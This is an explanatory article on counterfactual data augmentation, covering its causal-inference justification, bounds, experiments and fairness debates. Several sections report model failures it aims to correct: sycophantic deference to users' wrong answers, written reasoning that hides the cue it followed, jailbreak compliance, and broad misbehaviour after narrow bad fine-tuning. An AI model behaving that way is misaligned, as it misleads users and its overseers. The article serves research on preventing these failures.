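# The causal assumptions behind counterfactual data augmentation as an alignment technique

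## Counterfactual pairs, causal models and spurious correlation

Counterfactual data augmentation trains machine-learning models on pairs of texts that differ by a small edit to one attribute, such as a person's gender or an opinion the user has voiced. The training labels show whether the model's output should change with that attribute. Researchers in natural language processing named the method in 2018, when they used it to counter gender stereotypes. Others have since applied it to text classifiers, language models, and reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its justification comes from causal inference, the study of how changing one thing affects others.

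Suppose a user asks a language model, "Which planet has more mass, (A) Jupiter or (B) Saturn?" In a second version of the prompt, the user adds, "I think the answer is B." The correct answer is A in both cases, but language models are known to get prompts like the second one wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which cues of this sort, when they pointed to a wrong option, lowered accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning defended the wrong answer without mentioning the cue. Developers who train a model on both versions, with A as the target for each, want it to learn not to change its answer to a factual question because of a user's guess.

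Teaching a model to ignore the user's suggestion is different from teaching it to disagree with the user. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) pick the suggested option at random, so that the imaginary user is sometimes right, because they want the model's reasoning to be uncorrelated with the suggestion. If the suggestions were always wrong, a model could do well in training by rejecting whatever the user proposed, which would replace one bias with another.

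### Pairs that keep the label and pairs that flip it

The Jupiter pair is label-preserving, meaning that both texts carry the same label. Training on them teaches invariance and corrects over-sensitivity, where a model's output changes when it should not. Label-flipping pairs, whose two texts carry different labels, address the opposite error, under-sensitivity, where something important in the text changes and the output does not.

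A simple example comes from natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, supports or contradicts another, the hypothesis. The premise "A man in a red coat is sleeping on the train" supports the hypothesis "A man is asleep". Changing "sleeping" to "reading" makes the premise contradict the hypothesis, so the label must change too, while the irrelevant details, the coat and the train, stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) automates this procedure by instructing a language model to keep the hypothesis fixed and edit the premise as little as possible until the relation between them matches a chosen target label.

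*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith et al., 2021) expresses the difference between label-preserving and label-flipping pairs in causal notation. X is the text, Y is its correct label, and Z is an attribute that should be irrelevant. A label-preserving pair consists of X and X(Z = z′), the text as it would have been with a different value of Z and the same label. A label-flipping pair consists of X and X(Y = y′), the text as it would have been with a different label and every other influence on it unchanged.

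Making a model less sensitive to irrelevant changes can also make it miss relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits. The researchers examined a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the test images, to give the same output as long as no pixel changed by more than a fixed amount. They then found changes within that limit that, to human judges, turned the digit into a different one. The classifier agreed with the judges on 60% of these images when an algorithm had made the changes, and on 12% when people had made them by hand. Its designers had used the size of a pixel change as a proxy for a change of meaning, but a small pixel change could turn one digit into another. The same hazard exists for text. Tests of invariance have to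 be accompanied by tests of sensitivity, because a model that gave the same answer to every input would pass any test of invariance.

### Causal models and the three steps of a counterfactual

The phrase "the text as it would have been" needs a definition, and structural causal models provide one. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, such a model consists of background variables that come from outside, a set of variables to explain, a function for each of these that computes its value from its causes and its background noise, and a probability distribution over the background variables. A lecture example in the University of Lübeck's *Counterfactuals* has three equations, for the encouragement a pupil receives (E), the homework the pupil does (H) and the exam score (S):

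```
E = u_E
H = 0.5·E + u_H
S = 0.7·E + 0.4·H + u_S
```

The u terms, or background noise, stand for everything else about the pupil that affects each quantity, such as talent or a quiet place to work.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. Setting homework to 2, for which the standard notation is do(H = 2), means replacing the second equation with H = 2 and leaving the other two unchanged. The altered model predicts what would happen to pupils in general if a rule made everyone do two units of homework.

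A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. For example, Joe received encouragement of 0.5, did 1 unit of homework and scored 1.5. Calculating what he would have scored with twice the homework takes three steps.

- *Abduction* infers the background noise from what happened. Joe's u_H is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and his u_S is 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75.
- *Action* changes the variable: H = 2 replaces the homework equation.
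- *Prediction* recomputes the score with Joe's own noise put back in: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90.

Two other questions about the same number of homework units have different answers. If all the noise terms average zero, and encouragement and homework are normally distributed with a variance of 1, pupils who happen to do 2 units of homework score 1.5 on average, partly because pupils who work that hard tend to have received more encouragement. Pupils whom a rule forces to do 2 units score 0.8 on average, because the rule does not change their encouragement. Joe would have scored 1.90. Bareinboim and colleagues label the three cases, in order, seeing, doing and imagining. They illustrate the difference between the last two with a headache: "Will aspirin cure it?" is a question about an intervention, while "Was it the aspirin that cured it?" is a question about a counterfactual.

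Counterfactual questions demand more than interventional ones because they require the abduction step. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that the procedure without abduction answers only interventional questions. Abduction carries the background conditions of the real case over into the imagined one, which *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes as an assumption of this way of computing counterfactuals. An experiment does not reveal those conditions, since no one can watch Joe sit the same exam twice, once with each amount of homework. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not settle interventional questions, and observational and interventional data together do not settle counterfactual ones. Answering these questions requires knowledge or assumptions about the mechanism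 that the data do not supply.

A believable edit of a text can differ widely from the text's true counterfactual. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) describes a toy model of product reviews in which 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. Straightforward reviewers write positively about what they like and negatively about what they dislike. Sarcastic reviewers write neutrally about what they like and positively about what they dislike. An intervention that made all reviewers dislike the product would yield negative reviews 90% of the time. But only a sarcastic reviewer who likes the product writes a neutral review, so if that reviewer had disliked it, the review would have been positive. An editor who rewrote the neutral review as a complaint would therefore produce the wrong counterfactual.

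### How spurious correlations get into text

Counterfactual pairs are useful because ordinary training data contain correlations that a model should not rely on. Feder and colleagues call a correlation spurious when some factor carries information, in the training data, about both the text's features and the label, but the link between that factor and the label need not hold in other data. Confounding and selection can each produce such correlations.

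Confounding produces a correlation through a common cause. In an example from Feder and colleagues, a research centre trains a classifier to detect a medical condition from doctors' notes gathered at several hospitals, which differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write. Suppose that 80% of patients at one hospital and 20% at another have the condition, that the two contribute equally many records, and that the first opens every record with a standard paragraph that the second never uses. In the pooled data, 80% of records with the paragraph describe patients with the condition, compared with 20% of records without it. Within either hospital, the paragraph doesn't help predict the condition. A classifier trained on the pooled data will still rely on it, and will make mistakes at a third hospital where staff write differently.

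Selection can produce a spurious correlation without a common cause, through the way examples get into the dataset. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes a deliberate example made from restaurant reviews. The experimenters kept only positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that do not. This filter, rather than any habit among diners, made the mention of ambiance a perfect predictor of sentiment in the 4,038 remaining training examples. Models trained on them learned to predict a positive sentiment whenever the word appeared.

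The same thing can happen with the user's opinion in the Jupiter question. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the user proposes a solution that is always correct. Agreeing with the user therefore led to the right response as reliably as doing the arithmetic, and as a side effect the model learned to endorse wrong solutions too. The dataset contained no mistaken users, and a counterfactual pair can add one by including a wrong suggestion in its second prompt.

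### From swapped pronouns to alignment

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term counterfactual data augmentation. It studied systems including coreference resolution programs, which identify the words in a text that refer to the same person. Such a program should link "doctor" to "he" in "The doctor ran because he is late", and to "she" just as strongly in the matching sentence, but the programs tested did not. Counterfactual data augmentation adds, for every training text x with label y, a copy c(x) with the gendered words swapped and y unchanged. On one system, this cut the measured gap between the two pronouns, averaged over occupations, by 66%, while accuracy on the ordinary test set went from 67.2 to 67.4. Without augmentation, the bias grew as training continued.

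Lu and colleagues' edit left gendered words unchanged where they referred to someone with a proper name, so that Queen Elizabeth would not become a king. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that this exception can reinforce gender associations. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and then refers to him as "he", the copy keeps the "he", so the association between "he" and "executive" now occurs twice. Their version also swaps first names, matching each male name with a female name that is about as frequent and as strongly associated with one gender. They also proposed rewriting a random half of the documents instead of copying all of them, because a corpus in which nearly every sentence has a copy has word counts unlike those of natural text. When names were swapped too, words that had carried a gender stereotype clustered much less by gender,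 with cluster purity falling by 49% on average.

Swapping word pairs is also insufficient in languages where other words must agree with a noun's gender. In Spanish, changing *ingeniero* to *ingeniera* requires changing the article and adjective too, so *el ingeniero experto* becomes *la ingeniera experta*. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) built a model that infers which other words must change after one noun is edited. Across four languages, it reduced stereotyping in language models by a factor of 2.5 on average without making their output less grammatical. However, it struggled with phrases such as "an engineer and a writer", where it did not detect that both nouns referred to one person. A faithful edit must change the attribute and everything in the text that depends on it,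 and a list of word pairs covers only some of those changes.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) used human editors to make minimal changes to existing texts.

Alignment researchers adopted the method because several of their problems have the same form as the Jupiter pair. A model behaves well on a plain request and badly on the same request with something irrelevant attached. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) describe two failures this way. In sycophancy, a model adopts the user's mistaken belief, and in a jailbreak, it grants a harmful request because of the text wrapped around it. They argue that it can be better to treat these as failures of consistency than to specify the ideal response to every prompt. A fixed set of ideal responses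 goes out of date when a developer revises its guidelines, but consistency training can use the model's current answer to the plain request as the target for the altered one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses pairs of answers labelled as ties to teach reward models to ignore irrelevant differences.

Ordinary alignment training may also make unwanted sensitivity worse. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, raised the overall quality of responses but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. Because some requests call for different answers to different people, they labelled each pair by whether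 the difference matters to a correct response.

A more recent use targets harmful behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers, such as unsound legal advice, can make a language model misbehave broadly. Mixing in examples of good behaviour suppresses this, but the misbehaviour returns when a prompt resembles the bad data. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) attribute this to a spurious correlation, since the context of the bad data occurs only with misaligned answers in the training mix. They copied half of the safe examples and added to each copy a sentence from a random training prompt, keeping the safe answer unchanged. On a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on bad security, legal and medical advice, the share of misaligned answers to prompts with a cue from the relevant field fell from 18.9% to 2.6% for security, from 41.9%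 to 6.1% for law and from 58.2% to 12.8% for medicine.

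## The argument that training on counterfactual pairs removes a shortcut

Training on label-preserving pairs discourages a model from using the attribute that differs between the two texts, because each value of the attribute now occurs equally often with every label. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) formalized this argument as a theorem, bounded the harm from imperfect edits, and tested the method on medical notes and restaurant reviews. Their motivating example is another shortcut in hospital notes. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style predicts the diagnosis. They propose training the classifier on each note as every caregiver would have written it.

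### Distributions that differ in a single link

The argument uses four variables. Y is the label, in this case the patient's condition. C is the attribute, in this case the caregiver, and X is the text of the note. X* stands for the core features, meaning everything in the note that bears on the condition and that the caregiver's style does not affect. The label produces the core features, and the core features and the attribute together produce the text. Y and C are correlated, but neither causes the other. The probability of any combination is then a product of four factors:

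```
P(X | X*, C) · P(X* | Y) · P(Y) · P̃(C | Y)
```

The first three factors stay fixed, but the last one, the frequency of each attribute value among examples with a given label, can be anything. Varying it produces a family of distributions that includes the training distribution and others in which the correlation between Y and C is weaker or reversed. Feder and colleagues assume that the deployment distribution belongs to this family and that some function of the text, which need not be known, would recover X* exactly. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) had already defined such a family and proved the central result for it in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. Their running example was an image classifier that recognises an object by its background.

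One member of the family is the uncorrelated distribution, in which each attribute value is equally common under every label. According to Lemma 1 of Feder and colleagues, the most accurate classifier for this distribution uses only the core features and has the same error rate on every member of the family. It is also minimax optimal, meaning no other classifier has a lower worst-case error rate across the family.

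The joint distribution of X* and Y is the same throughout the family, so any classifier that uses only X* has the same error rate on every member. On the uncorrelated distribution, C carries no information about Y, so the rest of the text adds nothing to X*, and the best classifier uses X* alone. No other classifier can have a lower error rate on that distribution. Since the distribution belongs to the family, no other classifier can have a lower worst-case error rate across the family.

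Developers cannot sample from the uncorrelated distribution directly, because their data contain the correlation. They can, however, take each of their N examples, write one copy for each of the K values of C, keep the original label on every copy, and average the model's loss over all N × K texts. If the copies are true counterfactuals, the expected value of this average equals the expected loss on the uncorrelated distribution:

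```
augmented loss = (1/K) · Σ_c E[ loss(h(X(c)), Y) ]
               = (1/K) · Σ_c E[ loss(h(X), Y) | do(C = c) ]
               = loss on the uncorrelated distribution
```

Here h is the classifier and X(c) is the text as it would have been with the attribute set to c. The step from the first line to the second depends on C not causing Y. The patient would have had the same condition whoever wrote the note, so the original label is right for the copy too. The copies with their labels therefore follow the distribution that an intervention on C would produce. The last step holds because averaging over all the interventions with equal weight makes C uniform and independent of Y. Other methods pursue the same invariance without editing text, by penalising statistical signs of dependence on the attribute. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) points out that augmentation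 enforces the invariance directly.

### A worked example

Suppose a model grades solutions to mathematics problems, and half the solutions are correct. The model can use one core feature, whether the working looks sound, which matches the true grade 80% of the time. It can also use one attribute, whether the user says the solution is correct, which matches the true grade 90% of the time in the training data. The two are independent among solutions with the same true grade. The table gives the expected counts for 1,000 solutions, first as collected and then with each solution included under both versions of the user's opinion.

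| Working looks sound | User says "correct" | Raw data: correct / incorrect | With both copies: correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 360 / 10 | 400 / 100 |
| yes | no | 40 / 90 | 400 / 100 |
| no | yes | 90 / 40 | 100 / 400 |
| no | no | 10 / 360 | 100 / 400 |

In the raw data, the working shifts the odds by a factor of four and the user's opinion shifts them by a factor of nine. Where they conflict, in the two middle rows, the user is right 90 times for every 40 times the working is right. The best predictor therefore follows the user in every row and scores 90%. If the correlation reverses at deployment, so that users are right 10% of the time, the same predictor scores 10%, and it would score zero on the population in the family whose users are always wrong.

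With both copies in the training set, the user's opinion no longer helps predict whether a solution is correct. Solutions with sound working are correct four times out of five whatever the user says, so the best predictor relies on the working. It scores 80% on the augmented data, on data like the original, and on data with the correlation reversed.

The raw data alone could not have led to this result, because nothing in them marks one feature as legitimate and the other as a shortcut. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) makes the same point with a toy model in which both kinds of feature play similar roles in generating the data, so a learner could not tell them apart. The counterfactual copies add the information that changing the user's opinion does not change the grade.

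The model trained on both copies is less accurate than one that follows the user wherever users are right more than 80% of the time. Where users remain right 90% of the time, the difference is ten percentage points. Minimax optimality protects against the worst member of the family, so its value to a developer depends on how far the correlation could plausibly move. In alignment, developers may also want the invariance for reasons other than average accuracy, since a grader that repeats the user's opinion is useless to a user who wants that opinion checked.

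### What imperfect edits do to the guarantee

Real edits only approximate the true counterfactuals. Lemma 2 of Feder and colleagues bounds the resulting error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

```
error on uncorrelated data  ≤  error on the augmented training set
                             + √( log(1/δ) / N )
                             + (1/K) · Σ_c d( edited texts for c, true texts for c )
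                             + λ
```

Training minimises the first term on the right. The second term is sampling error, which is about 1.7 percentage points with 10,000 original examples and 95% confidence. N counts only the original examples, so writing more copies of each text does not reduce this error. Feder and colleagues warn against treating the copies as more data in the usual sense, because they add knowledge of how the attribute affects the text. The second term also assumes that the classifier was fixed in advance. If training selects it from many candidates, a full guarantee would need a further allowance for the size of the candidate set.

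The third term measures how far the edited texts are from the true counterfactuals. For each attribute value, d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of texts, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. It is zero when the distributions match and one when they do not overlap. Collecting more examples does not shrink this term, because a rewriting model that systematically misrepresents a caregiver's style will do so however many notes it rewrites.

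This distance compares texts and ignores their labels. If an editor made every favourable review unfavourable and vice versa but kept the old labels, every label would be wrong. If the two kinds of review were equally common, the overall mix of texts could still be right, and the distance would then be zero. The last term, λ, has to account for such cases.

The paper defines λ in two ways. In the appendix, which contains the proof, λ is the sum of the best uncorrelated-data classifier's error rates on the augmented data and on the uncorrelated data. In the main text, λ is how much worse the best classifier for augmented data does on uncorrelated data than the best possible classifier. Feder and colleagues write that this difference vanishes as the counterfactuals improve. The proof supports only the sum, which does not vanish when the core features predict the label imperfectly. In the grading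 example, the sum is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 even with perfect edits, so the upper bound on the error rate would be about 60% for a classifier whose true error rate is 20%.

The bound is unnecessary when the edits are perfect, because the two losses are then equal. For imperfect edits, Lemma 2 is more useful for listing the sources of error than for predicting accuracy.

### Reweighting the data instead

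A developer could also reach the uncorrelated distribution without editing anything. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by

```
w = P(Y) · P(C) / P(Y, C)
```

which is large for rare combinations of label and attribute and small for common ones. In the grading example, the 900 solutions about which the user is right each get a weight of 0.56, and the 100 about which the user is wrong each get a weight of 5. The two groups then count equally, and the weighted data favour the core feature by four to one in every row of the table. With unlimited data, reweighting and perfect augmentation lead to the same classifier.

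With limited data, reweighting relies heavily on the exceptions. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted solutions are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones, or about 40 if users were right 99% of the time. Makar and colleagues note that reweighting alone leads to high variance, and they have to assume that every combination of label and attribute occurs in the training distribution. That assumption fails when the user is always right, as in the arithmetic problems described earlier, so reweighting cannot help there, but edited copies can.

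Feder and colleagues' error bound for reweighting includes a factor that grows with the dependence between Y and C, and their bound for augmentation has no such factor. But reweighting uses only real texts, so its bound has no counterpart to the third term of Lemma 2. Augmentation should therefore do better when data are scarce and the correlation is strong, and reweighting should catch up as the dataset grows, unless the edits are very good.

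Reweighting has another problem in large neural networks. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) studied models with enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. They proved that reweighting produces the same model as ordinary training, or nearly the same, for linear models and very wide networks trained with a squared-error loss. In the linear case, each update adds some combination of the training examples to the parameters, and only one such combination fits all the examples, whatever their weights. They illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, reweighting, and a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group all converged to the same model.

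*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that removing majority examples helped overparameterized models, while giving more weight to minority examples did not. In the grading example, removing examples this way would mean keeping only 100 of the 900 solutions about which the user is right, for a total of 200 training solutions. Neither approach is dependable when developers fine-tune existing models. In experiments on balancing the classes in a dataset, *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that weighting the loss or oversampling the smaller class could make performance collapse under standard settings, and that discarding data could lower accuracy on the group where the model did worst.

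The result of Zhai and colleagues does not apply to edited copies, because these are new examples. A model that fits both copies of a text exactly must give them the same output, and no weighting of the original texts imposes that requirement.

### The experiments of 2023

To produce the copies, Feder and colleagues needed to estimate what another caregiver would have written. In their example of a bad estimate, a caregiver usually sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. A language model that imitates this caregiver's notes might invent a high reading for a patient who has none, because it learned a fact about the patients as part of the caregiver's style. Their method, CATO, therefore uses auxiliary data such as laboratory results, medications and vital signs. It relies on the assumption that, among patients with matching records, which caregiver a patient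 sees is independent of what each caregiver would have written.

One version of CATO gives a language model notes by the target caregiver about similar patients and asks it to rewrite the original note in that caregiver's style. The other represents notes as vectors computed by a language model and edits them using difference-in-differences, a technique from economics. It finds a similar patient who had the same first caregiver but whose discharge summary was written by the target caregiver. It then takes the change from that patient's earlier note to their discharge summary and adds it to a note from earlier in the original patient's stay. The main clinical results come from this second version, so they concern edited vectors rather than rewritten text.

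The researchers trained the classifiers on MIMIC-III, a collection of notes from one Boston hospital, and tested them on notes from elsewhere. In detecting medical conditions, CATO raised precision by more than seven percentage points and recall by more than eight over ordinary training, averaged over five runs. It also beat reweighting and three other methods for learning stable predictors. Simply asking a language model for more examples helped slightly on notes from the original hospital, but did worse on outside notes than every method designed to handle changes of setting.

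The gain was smaller on a third clinical task, finding personal details left in anonymised notes. On outside notes, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 66.9 with ordinary training, 70.0 with reweighting and 71.9 with CATO. CATO's improvement over ordinary training came from precision, which rose from 53.3 to 59.8, while recall stayed at about 90.

In the restaurant experiment, the researchers planted a shortcut by selecting reviews so that mentioning the food had a correlation of 0.72 with a good overall rating. They then trained a simple classifier on word counts. For causal augmentation, they matched each review with others that had the same food rating and overall rating but differed in whether they mentioned the food, and asked GPT-4 to rewrite the review accordingly. They compared this with naive augmentation, which rewrote reviews in the style of randomly chosen ones,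 and with conditional augmentation, which matched reviews on their ratings without seeking a difference in food mentions.

| Training data | Accuracy, original reviews | Accuracy, planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighted | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Naive augmentation | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Conditional augmentation | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Causal augmentation (CATO) | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The naive version made accuracy slightly worse, which fits the theory, because rewriting reviews at random does not systematically change the link between food mentions and ratings. The size of CATO's advantage is less certain, because the table has no margins of error and the causal version added 2,537 reviews, compared with 1,000 for the naive version and 926 for the conditional one. The sample prompt in the appendix also includes an instruction to give the rewritten review the same score as the comparison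 review, but none to add or remove mentions of the food or to change how concise the review is. The labels stay correct only to the extent that the matching has already equalised the scores.

In a simulation, the researchers deliberately damaged the edits. They generated data with eight attribute values and known counterfactuals, then moved each copy only part of the way from its old attribute value to the new one. With 600 training examples, augmentation still outperformed the alternatives when the edits covered on average a fifth of the distance, even under a strong correlation. As the training set grew towards 2,000 examples, the augmented models levelled off, while reweighting kept improving and overtook the models trained on the most heavily damaged edits. The best score in that comparison was 0.849, from edits that covered 30% of the distance, against 0.934 for a classifier that had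 only the core features.

The two bounds predict this pattern, and it suggests that an incomplete edit can still be useful. However, the damage was mild, since the edits did not fully change the attribute but left the core features alone. A language model that rewrites a medical note can both fail to change the attribute fully and alter the core features.

### Later tests

*Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the version of CATO that rewrites notes by prompting. Its example is a made-up discharge note that lists an antibiotic, a painkiller and an inhaler. The rewrite was supposed to change only the style, but it dropped the painkiller and the inhaler and added that the patient had shown a strong desire to return to normal activities. The sample rewrite in the 2023 paper also omits clinical information, including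 the patient's history of hypertension, shortness of breath and X-ray findings, which Feder and colleagues describe as a more concise style. If that rewrite were used to train a classifier to detect hypertension, its text would no longer support its label.

Cho and colleagues add a small medical language model that marks the clinical terms the rewriter must preserve. If the rewriter alone would corrupt a critical fact with probability p, the medical model marks a share r of such facts, and the rewriter fails to preserve a marked term with probability ε, then the expected rate of corruption is at most rε + (1 − r)p. For example, this bound is 3.8% when p is 20%, r is 90% and ε is 2%. The protection depends on knowing beforehand which words carry the core features.

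Matton, Picard and colleagues (October 2026) describe a test closer to alignment in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They applied the same causal structure to a grading task much like the worked example. They added one of three sentences to each mathematical solution, in which the user calls it correct, calls it incorrect or is unsure. They then fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on data where the "incorrect" sentence followed 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking everything backwards gives 0.

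Models trained to predict only the grade had an average AUROC of 0.964 on test data with the same correlation as their training data, and 0.077 when the correlation was reversed. Models trained on a balanced dataset, where each sentence was equally common after right and wrong solutions, performed almost the same on all three test sets, as Lemma 1 predicts. They scored 0.791 with the correlation reversed, 0.788 with no correlation and 0.786 with the original correlation. As expected, they did much worse than the biased models where the shortcut still worked. The models already relied on the shortcut before any fine-tuning, scoring 0.948 when the user's opinion indicated the correct grade and 0.113 when the correlation was reversed.

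Each solution appeared in the balanced dataset with only one of the sentences, so the dataset was not made of pairs. The experiment therefore supports the claim that learning from uncorrelated data produces a stable model, but it does not show whether training on edited copies works as well.

Matton and colleagues used edited copies at test time, without retraining. They ran the biased models on each test solution with each of the three sentences in turn and averaged the predictions, which raised AUROC on the reversed data from 0.077 to 0.676. They prove that, for an ideal model under this causal structure, changing the attribute shifts the log-odds of the prediction by the same amount whatever the core features are. In the worked example, the user's opinion adds or subtracts log 9 regardless of the working. Averaging over the same set of edits for every text therefore ranks the texts as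 the core features alone would.

### The premises

The argument from counterfactual pairs to a model without the shortcut needs five premises.

1. The attribute should not affect the right output. The theorem describes the best classifier among those that ignore C, and gives no reason to want one. If users' opinions were legitimate evidence about a solution, a grader that ignored them would be discarding information.

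2. The assumed causal graph is right. The proof requires that C causes neither the label nor the core features, and that deployment changes only the link between C and Y. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, extend the result to several other graphs. For training on augmented data alone, they require the attribute to be "purely spurious", which means that the text has no information about the label beyond the attribute and the part of the text that the attribute leaves unaffected. Without this condition, their theorem requires training to force the model's internal representation to be identical across the copies.

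3. The edits are faithful. Each copy must be the text as it would have been with another value of C. If the edits also alter core features, or change the attribute only in part, the augmented loss is no longer the loss on the uncorrelated distribution.

4. The labels on the edited texts are right. Copying the original label is correct only if the edit leaves the true answer unchanged, and the third term of Lemma 2 cannot detect a failure of this kind.

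5. The pairs have coverage, and the learner extends the invariance beyond them. The theorem of Wang and Veitch requires edits that produce every possible value of the attribute. A second shortcut that the edits never touch would survive: if the length of a solution also agreed with the grade 90% of the time, the best predictor on the augmented data in the worked example would follow length. Even with complete edits, the equality between the two losses concerns averages over unlimited data, while training uses a finite set of pairs. Wang and Veitch note that deep networks sometimes memorise the particular transformations they train on and fail on new ones. A model could learn to disregard "I think this solution is correct" and still defer to a user who expresses the same opinion in other words.

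## Deciding which attributes should not matter

The first premise, that the attribute should not affect the right output, is a judgement about how a model ought to behave. Data can show how well an attribute predicts a label, but not whether a model should use it. Much of the debate about this judgement concerns race and sex in automated decisions, such as lending and university admissions, and centres on a definition called counterfactual fairness.

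### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor fair to a person if it would make the same prediction in a world where that person had belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other observed characteristics, U the background variables and Ŷ the prediction. For every person with X = x and A = a, every prediction y and every alternative value a′, the definition requires

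```
P( Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a )  =  P( Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a )
```

Both sides start from the facts about the actual person, which is the abduction step described earlier. The right-hand side then changes A and everything A causes, and keeps the rest fixed.

Their best-known example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges members of that race, even if its formula doesn't use race. In a simple linear version, a driver's preference for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. A driver with X = 1 has U = 0 if A = 1, and U = 1 if A = 0. A fair price depends on X − A, which equals U, so the insurer must charge these two drivers differently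 although they like red cars equally. The insurer needs to know a driver's race to remove its influence on the price, so deleting an attribute from a model's input does not make the model invariant to it.

Kusner and colleagues (2017) treat the choice of A as an input to the problem, whatever notion of fairness a developer adopts. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, calls this choice a value judgement that no automated procedure should make.

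### Swapping identity words in text

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) adapted the definition to classifiers that detect toxic comments. One such classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The adapted definition, counterfactual token fairness, requires |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, where f is the classifier's score, x′ is any copy of the comment x with one identity word swapped for another, and ε is a small tolerance. This is narrower than the original definition because it changes the identity word without changing other words that depend on it. Turning "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple", for example, would require changing "church" as well.

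Garg and colleagues do not require equal toxicity scores for some pairs, which they call asymmetric counterfactuals. "That's so gay" is more likely to be toxic than "That's so straight", because people on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult and seldom use "straight" that way. Forcing equal scores could harm the more vulnerable group. To avoid such pairs, they concentrated on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic, since a harmless remark usually stays harmless when the identity term is swapped. Exceptions include a harmless comment about "black power" that becomes one about "white power".

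They trained classifiers on Wikipedia comments and measured the average difference in predicted toxicity between a comment and its swapped copies. The first of three methods replaced every identity word with the same placeholder. The second was ordinary augmentation, which kept the original label on each copy. The third added a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the scores of paired comments.

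| Method | Gap, non-toxic comments | Gap, toxic comments | Gap, non-toxic comments, unseen identity words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 |
| Penalty, strong | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Penalty on non-toxic pairs only, moderate | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.095 |

Augmentation barely reduced the gap on non-toxic comments. The penalty almost eliminated it, but also almost eliminated the gap on toxic comments, where a gap is often correct. Restricting the penalty to pairs from non-toxic comments did not prevent this, because it still made the classifier's internal representations of different identity words nearly identical. The classifier could therefore no longer distinguish those words in toxic comments.

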